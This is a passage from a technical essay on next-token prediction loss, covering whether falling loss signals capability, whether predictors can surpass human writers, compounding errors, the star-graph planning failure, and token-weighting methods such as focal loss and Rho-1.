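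An average loss doesn't show which tokens improved. In the 1,000-token program, a fall of 0.0032 nats was enough to make a nearly useless model succeed most of the time. OpenAI's loss fell by more than 50 times as much between o3 and the unreleased model of November 2026. That fall is large enough to include large improvements at decisive tokens, but it could also have come entirely from better guesses at names and comments. OpenAI could show which happened by publishing the loss on the tokens that its programmers' tests depend on.

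Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. The unreleased model's loss is only 0.03 to 0.05 nats above that range, so developers may soon reach it. He doesn't say what the capabilities will be, which makes the forecast hard to test.

### Better training, with less compute than expected

Both companies plotted loss against time, but Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute. The difference matters because Amodei's third premise is about what more of the same training can do. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and many used far fewer. That is less than a tenth of what GPT-5's pretraining would have used if it had followed the earlier trend.

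Kaplan explains that better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. Companies still need enormous amounts of compute to run experiments, do RL and produce synthetic training data.

The Claude losses therefore fell mainly because Anthropic changed how it trained its models, and only partly, if at all, because it trained them for longer or made them bigger. This makes them poor evidence of how far a fixed method would have gone with more compute. If pretraining still consists mainly of next-token prediction, as Pachocki describes it, they are better evidence about the objective Amodei was suspicious of, because developers kept finding ways to lower the loss without replacing it.

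Even if the loss stopped falling now, finished systems might keep improving. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing base models are good enough for later training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, though they say it is unclear how much future progress depends on better base models. Kaplan expects that developers barred from lowering the loss would switch to smaller, cheaper base models with very intensive RL.

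## Whether a predictor of human text is limited to human level

Another argument, different from Amodei's, is that a model would be stuck at human level even if training worked perfectly and its loss fell as low as possible. People wrote the text, so a model that predicts it perfectly has only learned to write what people write. In March 2023, Patel put this argument to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who rejected it. It is still common enough that a newsletter, AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, tries to refute it.

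Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a version of the argument in *Transcendence*. In their setup, several experts answer the same questions, and a reward measures how good each answer is. A perfect predictor learns the average of the experts' probabilities. If it samples its answers from that average, its expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards. If three chess players find the best move 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, the predictor finds it 40% of the time.

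The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. In real text, though, cardiologists write most of the detailed material on heart surgery, and plumbers write most of the detailed material on pipes. A perfect predictor would imitate whoever usually writes on a topic, so it could write competently on more topics than any single person. But to exceed the usual standard in any one field, it would need abilities the writers lacked or some way of producing better text than it learned from.

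### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Sutskever told Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. Human text comes from people's thoughts, feelings and ideas, and he thought a model could deduce all of these from prediction.

Yudkowsky goes further in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), arguing that predicting a text may require more intelligence than writing it. One example is the results section of a scientific paper. A biologist who reports that the treated mice lived longer is copying the outcome from her records, but a model has to predict the word "longer" from the description of the experiment, which may be more than any biologist could do.

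Suppose the mice live longer in half of such papers. A model that has learned no biology gives "longer" a probability of 50%, so its loss on that word is 0.69 nats. If the best specialists can predict the result correctly 80% of the time, a well-calibrated model that matches them has an average loss of 0.50. A similarly calibrated model that has learned more about the disease and is right 95% of the time has an average loss of 0.20. Improvement therefore still lowers the training loss after the model has overtaken the specialists. A scientist could give such a model a description of an experiment nobody has run and get the likely result.

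Yudkowsky's most extreme example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model has to factor the product to predict the primes. He also argues that anyone can make an error, but predicting which error a particular person will make takes a detailed understanding of that person.

These examples show that the objective keeps rewarding progress past human level, but not that a model will get that far. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post points out that the same is true of practically any task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi. Yudkowsky says that models obviously won't factor the products of large primes, even though the product determines the correct answer, which therefore has zero entropy. Amodei's worry is especially relevant here, because words that take more than human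 insight to predict probably make up a tiny share of all text. If models learn skills in order of how often they are used, they will learn the skills needed for those words very late.

A model can also be more capable than its writing suggests. A perfect predictor given a mediocre essay will continue it in a mediocre way, even if it could write a better one. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who reproduces someone's errors without being as error-prone herself. To draw out the hidden ability, Sutskever suggested asking the model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Even if no such person exists, he argued, a good enough model could extrapolate from ordinary people, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

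Sutskever offered no experiment to support this, and the prediction loss doesn't guarantee it. If nobody of that ability has written anything, training can't have corrected the model's guesses about what such a person would write. The suggestion depends entirely on how well the model generalises, and by 2025 Sutskever considered generalisation the models' greatest weakness.

### People are worse than small models at guessing the next token

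In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people predict the next token, the task that language models train on. Each participant saw part of a web page and guessed the next token, then saw the correct one and guessed the token after it. Over 18,530 guesses, participants were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same collection of text. GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every participant.

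Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. Unfamiliarity with tokens may explain part of the gap, which shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens. An earlier study by Goldstein and colleagues, using a podcast transcript, had a similar result. Fifty people's combined guesses were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

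A second game estimated people's loss, which the guessing game doesn't measure. Measuring it directly would take probabilities for some 50,000 tokens, more than anyone can write down, so 54 people compared two tokens at a time. One was the real next token and the other came from GPT-2 Small. Players said how likely each was to be the real one, which gives a ratio between the two. Enough of these ratios determine the player's probability for the correct token. Suppose only three tokens are possible, and a player thinks one is twice as likely as the correct token and another half as likely. The player's probability for the correct token is then 1/(1 + 2 + 0.5), or 29%. Shlegeris and colleagues sampled a few alternatives for each passage and weighted them to represent the whole vocabulary.

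By this estimate, people are worse at predicting the next token than GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters. The estimate is rough because it rests on 120 passages, players could choose from only 11 probabilities, and some found the scoring hard to understand. People who are bad at expressing confidence as a number would also do badly at this game, even if they knew the language well. But people also did worse than language models in the guessing game, which doesn't have that problem.

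Some older sources claim that people have a perplexity of 12, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to a study in which people rated how human various sentences seemed. That study's researchers fitted a curve to the ratings of weak models and extended it far beyond them, so the figure isn't a measurement of how well people predict text.

Human-level loss doesn't imply human-level capability. GPT-2 predicted text better than people did but wrote far less coherently. Writing coherently requires only one reasonable continuation, whereas predicting well requires the right probability for all of them, including details that don't affect whether the text makes sense. Measuring people's loss therefore wouldn't show where on OpenAI's loss curve models reach human-level capability. A model with the same loss as a person could be much less capable than that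 person, and the loss at which models match researchers may be far below anything a person could reach.

The result also doesn't show whether a model can outperform the people it learned from. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that models may beat people at next-token prediction by storing more general knowledge than people can, and might still be poor at planning.

### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

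Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model can outperform the people it learns from in chess, where skill is easy to measure. They used next-token prediction to train transformers with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess website. The training text contained only each game's moves and result, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three of its lower levels.

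The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 to 500 points above an opponent should score more than 90%. But the models outperformed the players they were trained on only at a low sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model samples moves in proportion to the probabilities it has learned, while near zero it almost always plays the most probable move.

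A low temperature works like a majority vote among the players. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, and the other 60% split evenly among six different mistakes. A model that samples at a temperature of 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time, but one that always plays the most probable move finds it every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can work even with a single teacher, provided the teacher is usually right and makes mistakes at random. Low-temperature sampling can also combine teachers who are each good at different things and guess at everything else.

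Lowering the temperature removes errors that differ from person to person, but it makes shared errors more frequent. If the 60% all make the same mistake, the most probable move is wrong, and a model at low temperature plays it every time.

The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think those players' moves were too similar for a vote to help. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. Moves did vary less in the datasets with stronger players, at least in positions that came up often enough to measure. Those positions were mainly openings and endgames, because most positions in the middle of a game occur only once. A simpler possibility is that a model this small can't play better than about 1500 without being given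 the board position, since the two successful models also levelled off there.

To find where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to evaluate 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's preferred move rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. The researchers conclude that most of the benefit came from a small share of positions, which fits the idea that a few decisive moves matter more than the rest. All of this improvement happened without any change in the model's parameters or pretraining loss.

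The chess result shows that a predictor can outperform the people it learned from, but voting doesn't take a model very far beyond them. A vote can't select a move that hardly any player would make, and Zhang and colleagues describe their result as just "denoising of errors", with no evidence of novel reasoning. If most programmers would write the same wrong comparison sign in an unusual loop, a model at low temperature would write it every time. A vote would also be a poor guide in research, which often advances when someone departs from what most of the field would do.

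### What the sceptics object to

Several prominent researchers doubt that prediction from text will reach human level, but they don't all blame the loss. Some of their objections would still apply if developers gave every token the right weight.

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, objects to both the loss and the data. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, he says that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen. An animal or a robot acts, sees the consequences and changes its behaviour. A model in pretraining never acts, he argues, so it has no goal and gets no feedback on whether what it says is right. Patel replies that language models have reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which suggests that they can acquire the goal of solving problems. Sutton answers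 that mathematics is computation, whereas people and machines have to learn about the physical world from experience.

The results sections of scientific papers partly answer Sutton's argument, because they report what happened. A model that predicts them well has learned something about the world as well as about scientists. But they don't answer the stronger part of his case, which is that a model trained on other people's experiments can't choose the next experiment or discover how its own actions turn out.

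Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* gives a more recent version of Sutton's view. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. He now counts language models as evidence both for and against this argument. They made it possible to use enormous amounts of computation, but the internet is finite and much smaller than the world. He calls synthetic data "a big mistake", because any program that generates it is far simpler than the world. He also complains that a model's parameters stop changing once people start using it, but this objection is to the training procedure and would apply under any loss. Sutton has a commercial interest in the question because he and Javed founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that keep learning.

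Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to all three: the loss, the data and the architecture. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He regards text as too thin a source and wants systems to learn from sights and sounds as well. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, first compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and then predicts the summary, so it doesn't have to predict every word or pixel. This has something in common with Amodei's worry, because in both cases a model that has to predict everything spends effort on details that don't matter. (LeCun also argues that small errors compound as a model writes, which is a separate claim about generating text step by step.)

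A robot using one of these models followed commands to move objects it had not seen before. So far, such systems handle only fairly short, specific tasks, and language models have a far longer record of improvement. Patel also has a good reply to the idea that text carries too little information. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), he points out that blind and deaf people take in much less sensory information than others and are just as intelligent. The quantity of sights and sounds therefore probably doesn't explain human ability, though some contact with the physical world may still be necessary.

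Sutskever's later doubts concern data and generalisation more than the loss. In November 2025, after leaving OpenAI and founding a rival company, he gave Patel a second interview, *Ilya Sutskever*. He called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and said that research now mattered more, because pretraining data was running out and a hundred times more scale would not transform everything. He thought the most fundamental problem was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He gave the example of a model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

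This is in tension with Sutskever's 2023 argument, which assumed that models generalise well enough to imitate a person cleverer than anyone alive. But The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that, two days after the article appeared, he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, though "something important" would still be missing. He declined to describe the principle he has in mind, so people outside his company can't assess it. He also suspected that RL was partly responsible for the models' uneven abilities, because developers choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on. Amodei's proposed remedy may therefore create new problems.

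Patel himself complains that models need far too much data. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a million-fold difference, though for models trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens the ratio is 50,000 to 500,000. He doubts that evolution accounts for the difference, because the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, far too small to hold the terabytes of parameters in a leading model.

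Larger models learn more from each token, but the Chinchilla law implies that size alone can't close this gap. Making a model infinitely large would remove only the part of the loss that comes from limited parameters. In the corrected fit, an infinitely large model would match Chinchilla's loss with about 190 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, but 190 billion is still more than 900 times what a person takes in. Patel, using the original constants, estimates that the possible reduction in tokens is about tenfold.

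The comparison has a weakness, because people never reach Chinchilla's loss. They predict text worse than GPT-2 Small does, yet they learn to drive, argue and program from comparatively little experience. People therefore need less data to acquire skills, which the scaling law doesn't cover. Patel mentions the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone's view that the most important product of evolution was a good set of loss functions for the brain to learn with. If so, people may learn quickly partly because their brains don't train on anything like next-token prediction.

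Inefficient learning matters less if a developer trains a model once and then uses it billions of times, but more where examples are scarce. Patel's cases in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on learning on the job include building a business and winning an election. Feedback on such work can take months or years, and a developer can't rerun an election a thousand times to see which decision won it. People cope by learning as they work. Current models don't update their parameters from the work they do for users, even though Patel estimates that 30% to 50% of an AI company's computing power goes into that work.

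Optimists reply that a model could keep six months of experience in its context, the text it can read at one time, without ever changing its parameters. Patel thinks this would become unmanageable as experience accumulated, and that compressing experience into the parameters is part of what makes learning general. His objection concerns scarce data and when learning stops, so it would apply whatever loss function the model was trained with.

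## Where step-by-step prediction learns the wrong procedure

LeCun's claim that small errors compound as a model writes depends on a difference between how developers train a model and how people use it. During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, which researchers call teacher forcing. If it would have chosen the wrong comparison sign in line 3 of a program, it still gets the right sign as input when it predicts line 4. When people use the model, nobody corrects line 3, so the model has to continue from its own mistake, which may look unlike anything in its training text.

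### Errors that compound

PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* describes the slide on which LeCun set out the argument. Let *e* (here not the mathematical constant) be the chance that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, then

chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct = (1 − *e*)^*n*

With *e* = 0.001, as in the earlier example of spread-out slips, 37% of 1,000-token answers are correct. With *e* = 0.01, 13% of 200-token answers are correct. However small *e* is, the share of correct answers approaches zero as answers get longer.

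Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct. Whether it applies to real systems depends on two assumptions, that errors are independent and that a model can't recover from one.

Independence is doubtful, if only because some problems are harder than others. Suppose a model never slips on half of its problems and slips on 0.2% of tokens in the other half. Its average error rate is still 0.1%, but it gets 57% of 1,000-token answers right instead of 37%, and 50% of 10,000-token answers instead of almost none. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

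Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that only about 5% to 10% of tokens really depend on distant text, and that the rest become easier to predict as an answer goes on. They are independent researchers who rely on other people's measurements, and these figures alone don't rule out exponential decay. If one token in twenty is risky and the model gets 2% of those wrong, the overall error rate is 0.1%, and the chance of a fully correct answer still falls exponentially with length. The decline is slower than exponential only if the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the answer does, which may be true of a long summary but is less likely for a long program.

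Recovery probably matters more, and its effect depends on whether the model can still fix a slip that it doesn't catch immediately. A model that repairs 80% of its slips immediately and never repairs the others has a lower *e*. It succeeds 82% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 14% of the time at 10,000. If the model instead has a 1% chance, at every token after a slip, of noticing and fixing it, the chance that its answer is on track settles at about 91%, however long the answer gets.

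A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* argues that models already correct their own mistakes when they write out their reasoning, as Llama-3-8B sometimes did in Lin's experiments, but how often they succeed is less clear. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out long tasks, cites a comparison of three models that tried to correct their answers without outside help. GPT-3.5, which initially got 66% of answers right, corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model, which initially got 94% right, corrected only 16.7%. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. If neither model spoiled any correct answers, the stronger model would still end with only about 5% of its answers wrong, compared with 25% for GPT-3.5. But the comparison suggests that scale may not improve a model's ability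 to correct its errors, though RL, which trains models on their own output, might.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) is more hopeful about compounding. It argues that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish, even though they look like diminishing returns on a loss curve. Under LeCun's formula, for example, a model with *e* = 0.001 succeeds half the time on answers of about 690 tokens, and halving *e* doubles that length. The paper also found that models can fail at long but straightforward tasks even when they are given the plan, so some failures on long tasks have causes other than poor planning.

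### When imitation does not get worse with length

The formula treats *e* as fixed. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied what happens to the error when a model learns from longer examples. They treat text prediction as a case of imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert from examples without seeing any reward. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

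shortfall in expected reward ≤ 8*R* × log(2*M*/δ) / *m*

*R* is the largest total reward an answer can earn, *M* is the number of candidate models, and *m* is the number of example answers. The formula doesn't include the length of the answer.

This is consistent with LeCun's algebra, because a longer example also gives the model more tokens to learn from. If training on enough examples brings the chance of any error in an answer down to 5%, the error rate per token is about 0.005% for 1,000-token answers and 0.0005% for 10,000-token answers.

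The proof also shows why teacher forcing can be good enough. Until the model first disagrees with the expert, it reads the same text in use as it would have read in training. The expert's text is therefore enough to calculate the chance that the model ever disagrees. After a disagreement, the model can lose at most *R*.

The guarantee holds under four conditions:

- Some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert exactly.
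- The model uses the same parameters at every position, as a transformer does. Otherwise the number of possible models grows with length.
- The total reward has a fixed maximum, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- Training brings the total loss over an answer, not only the average per token, close to its minimum.

Human writers don't always continue the same text in the same way. For experts who vary like this, Foster and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee. The shortfall may shrink only with the square root of the number of examples, so making it ten times smaller can take a hundred times as many examples instead of ten. The shortfall still doesn't grow with the length of the text.

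When Foster and colleagues lengthened the task from 50 steps to 500 in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator did not get noticeably worse. In their language experiment, a small transformer learned from an expert transformer how to close a series of brackets in the right order, and its errors increased with the length of the series. They explain that longer series are harder to complete, so the expert has to be more complex, and they found that the expert's weights did grow with length. The same is probably true of programs and proofs, since longer ones tend to be harder.

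In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) dropped the first condition. This is more realistic, because no model of limited size can reproduce all the text on the internet exactly. They measure error by how far the model's distribution over whole answers is from the true one. Even when a model with an error of ε² is available, next-token prediction can produce one whose error is roughly *H* × ε², where *H* is the number of tokens in the answer. For example, if an available model has an error of 0.01% and answers are 1,000 tokens long, the resulting model's error could be about 10%.

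A very capable model that never writes the letter Z helps show why next-token prediction can learn the wrong procedure. The model gives Z zero probability, so its loss is infinite on any text containing Z, and training favors a worse model that gives every letter some probability.

Giving more weight to decisive tokens would not remove this problem in the worst case. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that any method that adds up a separate loss for each token can multiply the best available model's error by a factor proportional to the answer's length, even with unlimited data. Their example is limited, though, because its models don't share parameters across positions and the best of them has an error of only 2^−*H*, where *H* is the answer's length in tokens. For a 20-token answer, that is about one in a million, and twenty times that is still only 0.002%. The general proof therefore shows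 that the error can multiply, but not that it becomes large enough to matter.

Another method avoids the growth by comparing how well candidate models fit whole answers, but it takes far too much computation to be practical. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can come close to eliminating the growth for a simple family of models with fixed features.

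### A first step that the model never learns

These theorems describe how good a predictor is once training has found the best fit to enough examples. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan built a simple task in which training does not find that fit.

The task is to find a route through a star-shaped graph, in which several paths lead from one start node. One path might run 7, 12, 45, 30 and another 7, 88, 3, 61. The model receives the connections in random order (3→61, 7→12, 45→30 and so on), followed by the start node, 7, and the goal, 61. It has to write 7, 88, 3, 61. Every graph has new random numbers, so the model needs a general method.

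Only the choice between 12 and 88 is difficult. The easiest way to choose is to work backwards from 61. The connection that ends in 61 begins with 3, and the one that ends in 3 begins with 88. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) points out that a model writing from left to right has to trace this whole chain before producing its first token.

Teacher forcing gives the model an easier way to predict everything after that choice. When the model has to predict 3, the correct 88 is already in its input, so it only needs to find the connection that begins with 88. This shortcut works for every later node, whatever the goal is. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. Once the model has learned the shortcut, the loss on the later nodes is close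 to zero, so they provide almost no further training signal.

The model now has to learn the whole backward search from its loss on the first node alone. Without the shortcut, it could have learned one link of the chain from each later node, starting with the node next to the goal. Instead, the training signal depends only on whether the final choice is right. Getting four of the five links right produces no better result than guessing, so training doesn't reward partial progress. With ten possible operations at each of five steps, there would be 100,000 combinations to search, and only one would lower the loss. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) also concludes that the shortcut absorbs the training signal from every token except one.

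Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large on 200,000 graphs and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. The table also includes two changes they tried making to the training. Path lengths include the start node.

| Graph | Guessing | Teacher forcing | Answer hidden in training | Answer written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
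| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

With ordinary teacher forcing, the model did no better than picking a path at random. A much smaller transformer also performed at chance, and so did Mamba, a different kind of network, so the transformer design didn't cause the failure.

To check their explanation, Bachmann and Nagarajan started each answer with a randomly chosen first node. On all but the 20-path graphs, the models followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. When a small transformer started from the correct first node, it completed paths of 40 nodes almost perfectly. So the models failed by choosing the wrong first node, rather than by compounding errors along the path.

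This example shows how a model can have a low loss without learning the token that decides whether its answer is right. If the model gives each of two paths a probability of 50% and predicts everything after the first choice perfectly, its loss is 0.69 nats on that first token and zero on the others. Half its answers are wrong, but its loss averages 0.035 nats per token over a 20-node answer, and would average 0.0007 over a 1,000-node answer.

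The model learns the wrong procedure here because it can predict the other tokens without learning anything useful for the first choice. Those tokens are perfectly predictable, so the cause isn't the noise that Amodei suspected. Giving the first node more weight would make its signal larger, but the signal still wouldn't indicate which part of the search to fix.

### Ways round the shortcut

One remedy is to hide the answer during training. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the correct nodes in the input with a dummy symbol, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large then learned the nodes near the goal first and worked back to the start. It solved some graphs almost perfectly but failed completely on the others. Models without pretraining failed on all but the simplest graph. The researchers think the task was too hard for the failing models to fit without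 the shortcut.

Writing the path backwards worked much better, because every step is then a simple look-up. A model could write the backward path first in a chain of thought, then give the answer in the usual order. Bachmann and Nagarajan recommend training on such intermediate steps, but they don't know how to write them for less structured tasks such as storytelling.

Later work reproduced the failure but found that it depends on the setting. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) again found accuracy at chance level. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, showed that teacher forcing can learn the task in other settings, and that part of the difficulty comes from how the task is represented. Training on the same graph with several different goals improved the results, perhaps because it makes clear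 that the right first node depends on the goal. Frydenlund also proved that transformers can in theory solve the task, and found settings in which a model that reads the whole sequence at once consistently solves it.

Training a model to predict several tokens ahead can also remove the shortcut. In *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025), one such method solved various star graphs on which teacher forcing fails. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) cautions that results for such methods depend on the supply of examples, and that some researchers generate new graphs for every training step while others reuse the same 200,000. The star graph is also unusually simple, with only one real decision, so *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) adds a branching tree that requires a decision at every step.

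Diffusion language models, which fill in missing tokens in any order, can start at the goal. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), they reached almost perfect accuracy on the star graph, but their training was unstable. They train on many random orders, and only those that run backwards from the goal give a reliable training signal.

Bachmann and Nagarajan say it is unclear whether the same failure extends to everyday writing. They found a milder version in three-digit addition, which a small transformer learned from fewer examples when it wrote the last digit first or trained with the answer hidden. They also speculate, without testing the idea, that novels could cause the failure. Suppose a hero's friend betrays him, and a later chapter reveals that the friend was a double agent. A model can predict the explanation from the earlier betrayal,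 so it may never learn that the author had to plan the explanation first.

### Which of these failures scale would fix

Compounding errors are a quantitative gap as long as *e* keeps falling, but closing the gap by scale alone would take a great deal of compute. If *e* fell in proportion to the reducible loss in the corrected Chinchilla fit, doubling the length of answer a model can manage would take 49 times the compute, and increasing it tenfold would take about 400,000 times. Recovering from errors would take far less compute, because it can stop the success rate from falling with length at all.

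Scale should also reduce the errors that arise because no available model fits the text exactly. A larger model can usually fit it more closely, which leaves less error to multiply. The theory doesn't predict how quickly these errors shrink as real language models grow.

The star graph is the best candidate for a qualitative barrier. Accuracy stayed at chance for both the small transformer and GPT-2 Large, although the training data contained plenty of examples of the decisive choice. But Bachmann and Nagarajan tested only a narrow range of sizes, with no model larger than GPT-2 Large. The failure is not strictly a barrier, because a long enough search would in principle find the right procedure. However, each additional step in the path multiplies the number of combinations to search, so extra compute would soon make little difference.

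More varied training data could help where more star graphs would not. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that a model that had already seen worked examples of path-finding might start close to the right procedure. Textbooks and forum posts contain many worked solutions, and a model that learns from them can write out its working before it answers. Finished proofs and software designs help less, because they often open with a choice whose reason becomes clear only later. More of these documents would give the model more chances to learn the shortcut, unless some of them also recorded how their writers made that first choice.

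## Changing the prediction loss

If more text of the same kind won't teach a model the right choice, a developer can keep the text and change how the loss scores the model's predictions. Researchers have tried several such changes, mostly on small models.

### Weighting tokens

A developer can give extra weight in the loss to a context or to particular tokens that may follow it. Extra weight on a context applies equally to every possible next token, so by the scoring-rule argument it doesn't change the ideal predictions.

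Extra weight on particular next tokens changes the ideal answer as well. If *q* is a token's true probability and *w* is its weight, the weighted loss is lowest when the model gives the token a probability of

*p* = *w* × *q* / (the sum of *w* × *q* over all tokens)

Suppose "less than" comes next 99% of the time and "less than or equal to" 1% of the time, and a developer weights the loss on the rarer sign ten times as heavily. The weighted values are 0.99 and 0.10, so an ideal model would give the rarer sign a probability of 0.10/1.09, or 9.2%, which is about nine times too high. If the preceding code determines which sign is correct, that sign has a true probability of 1 and the weights don't change the ideal prediction. The weighting therefore distorts predictions only where the preceding text doesn't determine the next token.

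Focal loss sets the weight automatically. Computer-vision researchers devised it for finding objects in photographs, where easy background regions vastly outnumber the objects. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as multiplying the loss on each token by a weight of (1 − *p*)^γ, where *p* is the probability that the model gave the correct token. With γ = 2, the weight is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and 0.0001 at 99%.

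Focal loss would largely fix the starvation that Shen and colleagues worry about. In the 1,000-token program, where the model gives the easy tokens 99% probability and the decisive ones 50%, focal loss cuts the easy tokens' total gradient from about 10 to about 0.003, but it cuts the decisive tokens' total only from 2.5 to about 1.5.

But focal loss gives even more weight to tokens that nobody could guess. A surname that the model predicted at 1% gets a weight of 0.98, almost four times that of the decisive sign. Focal loss also makes the ideal model underconfident. If one of two possible words comes next 80% of the time, a model minimizes focal loss with γ = 2 by giving that word a probability of only about 63%.

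### Training only on learnable tokens

A better weighting would distinguish between tokens that are hard because the model hasn't learned something and tokens that are unpredictable. *Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) tried to do this.

"Rho-1: Not All Tokens Are What You Need" first examines how ordinary training affects individual tokens. The researchers trained TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion more tokens from mathematical web pages and tracked its loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens. The loss fell notably on only 26% of these tokens. It stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11%, and rose on 12%.

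Their method needs a second model, called the reference model, which they train on a small amount of high-quality text. Each token in the main training data then gets a score:

excess loss = loss under the model in training − loss under the reference model

Only the tokens with the highest scores in each batch count towards the loss, though the model still reads all the others as context. Suppose a closing bracket has a loss of 0.01 under both the model in training and the reference model, a surname has losses of 6.0 and 5.9 respectively, and a comparison sign has losses of 0.69 and 0.05. The excess losses are 0, 0.1 and 0.64, so the comparison sign ranks first. Ranking by ordinary loss would have put the surname first. In effect, the reference model's loss is a rough estimate of the irreducible loss.

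For mathematics, the reference text was 500 million tokens of problems and solutions, some generated by GPT models and some curated by people. The researchers continued training TinyLlama and the larger Mistral-7B on about 15 billion tokens of web pages, counting 60% of the tokens in the loss for TinyLlama and 70% for Mistral. The table compares this with ordinary training on the same pages. GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH contains competition problems, and the average covers nine tests.

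| Model and training | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, all tokens | 6.4% | 2.4% | 21.6% |
| TinyLlama, selected tokens | 29.8% | 14.0% | 38.1% |
| Mistral-7B, all tokens | 42.9% | 22.2% | 55.8% |
| Mistral-7B, selected tokens | 66.9% | 31.0% | 66.2% |

These are very large gains from changing only which tokens count toward the loss. They also support the first premise, that the average loss is a poor guide to importance. Lower loss on the selected tokens went with higher accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, but lower loss on the rejected tokens went with lower accuracy.

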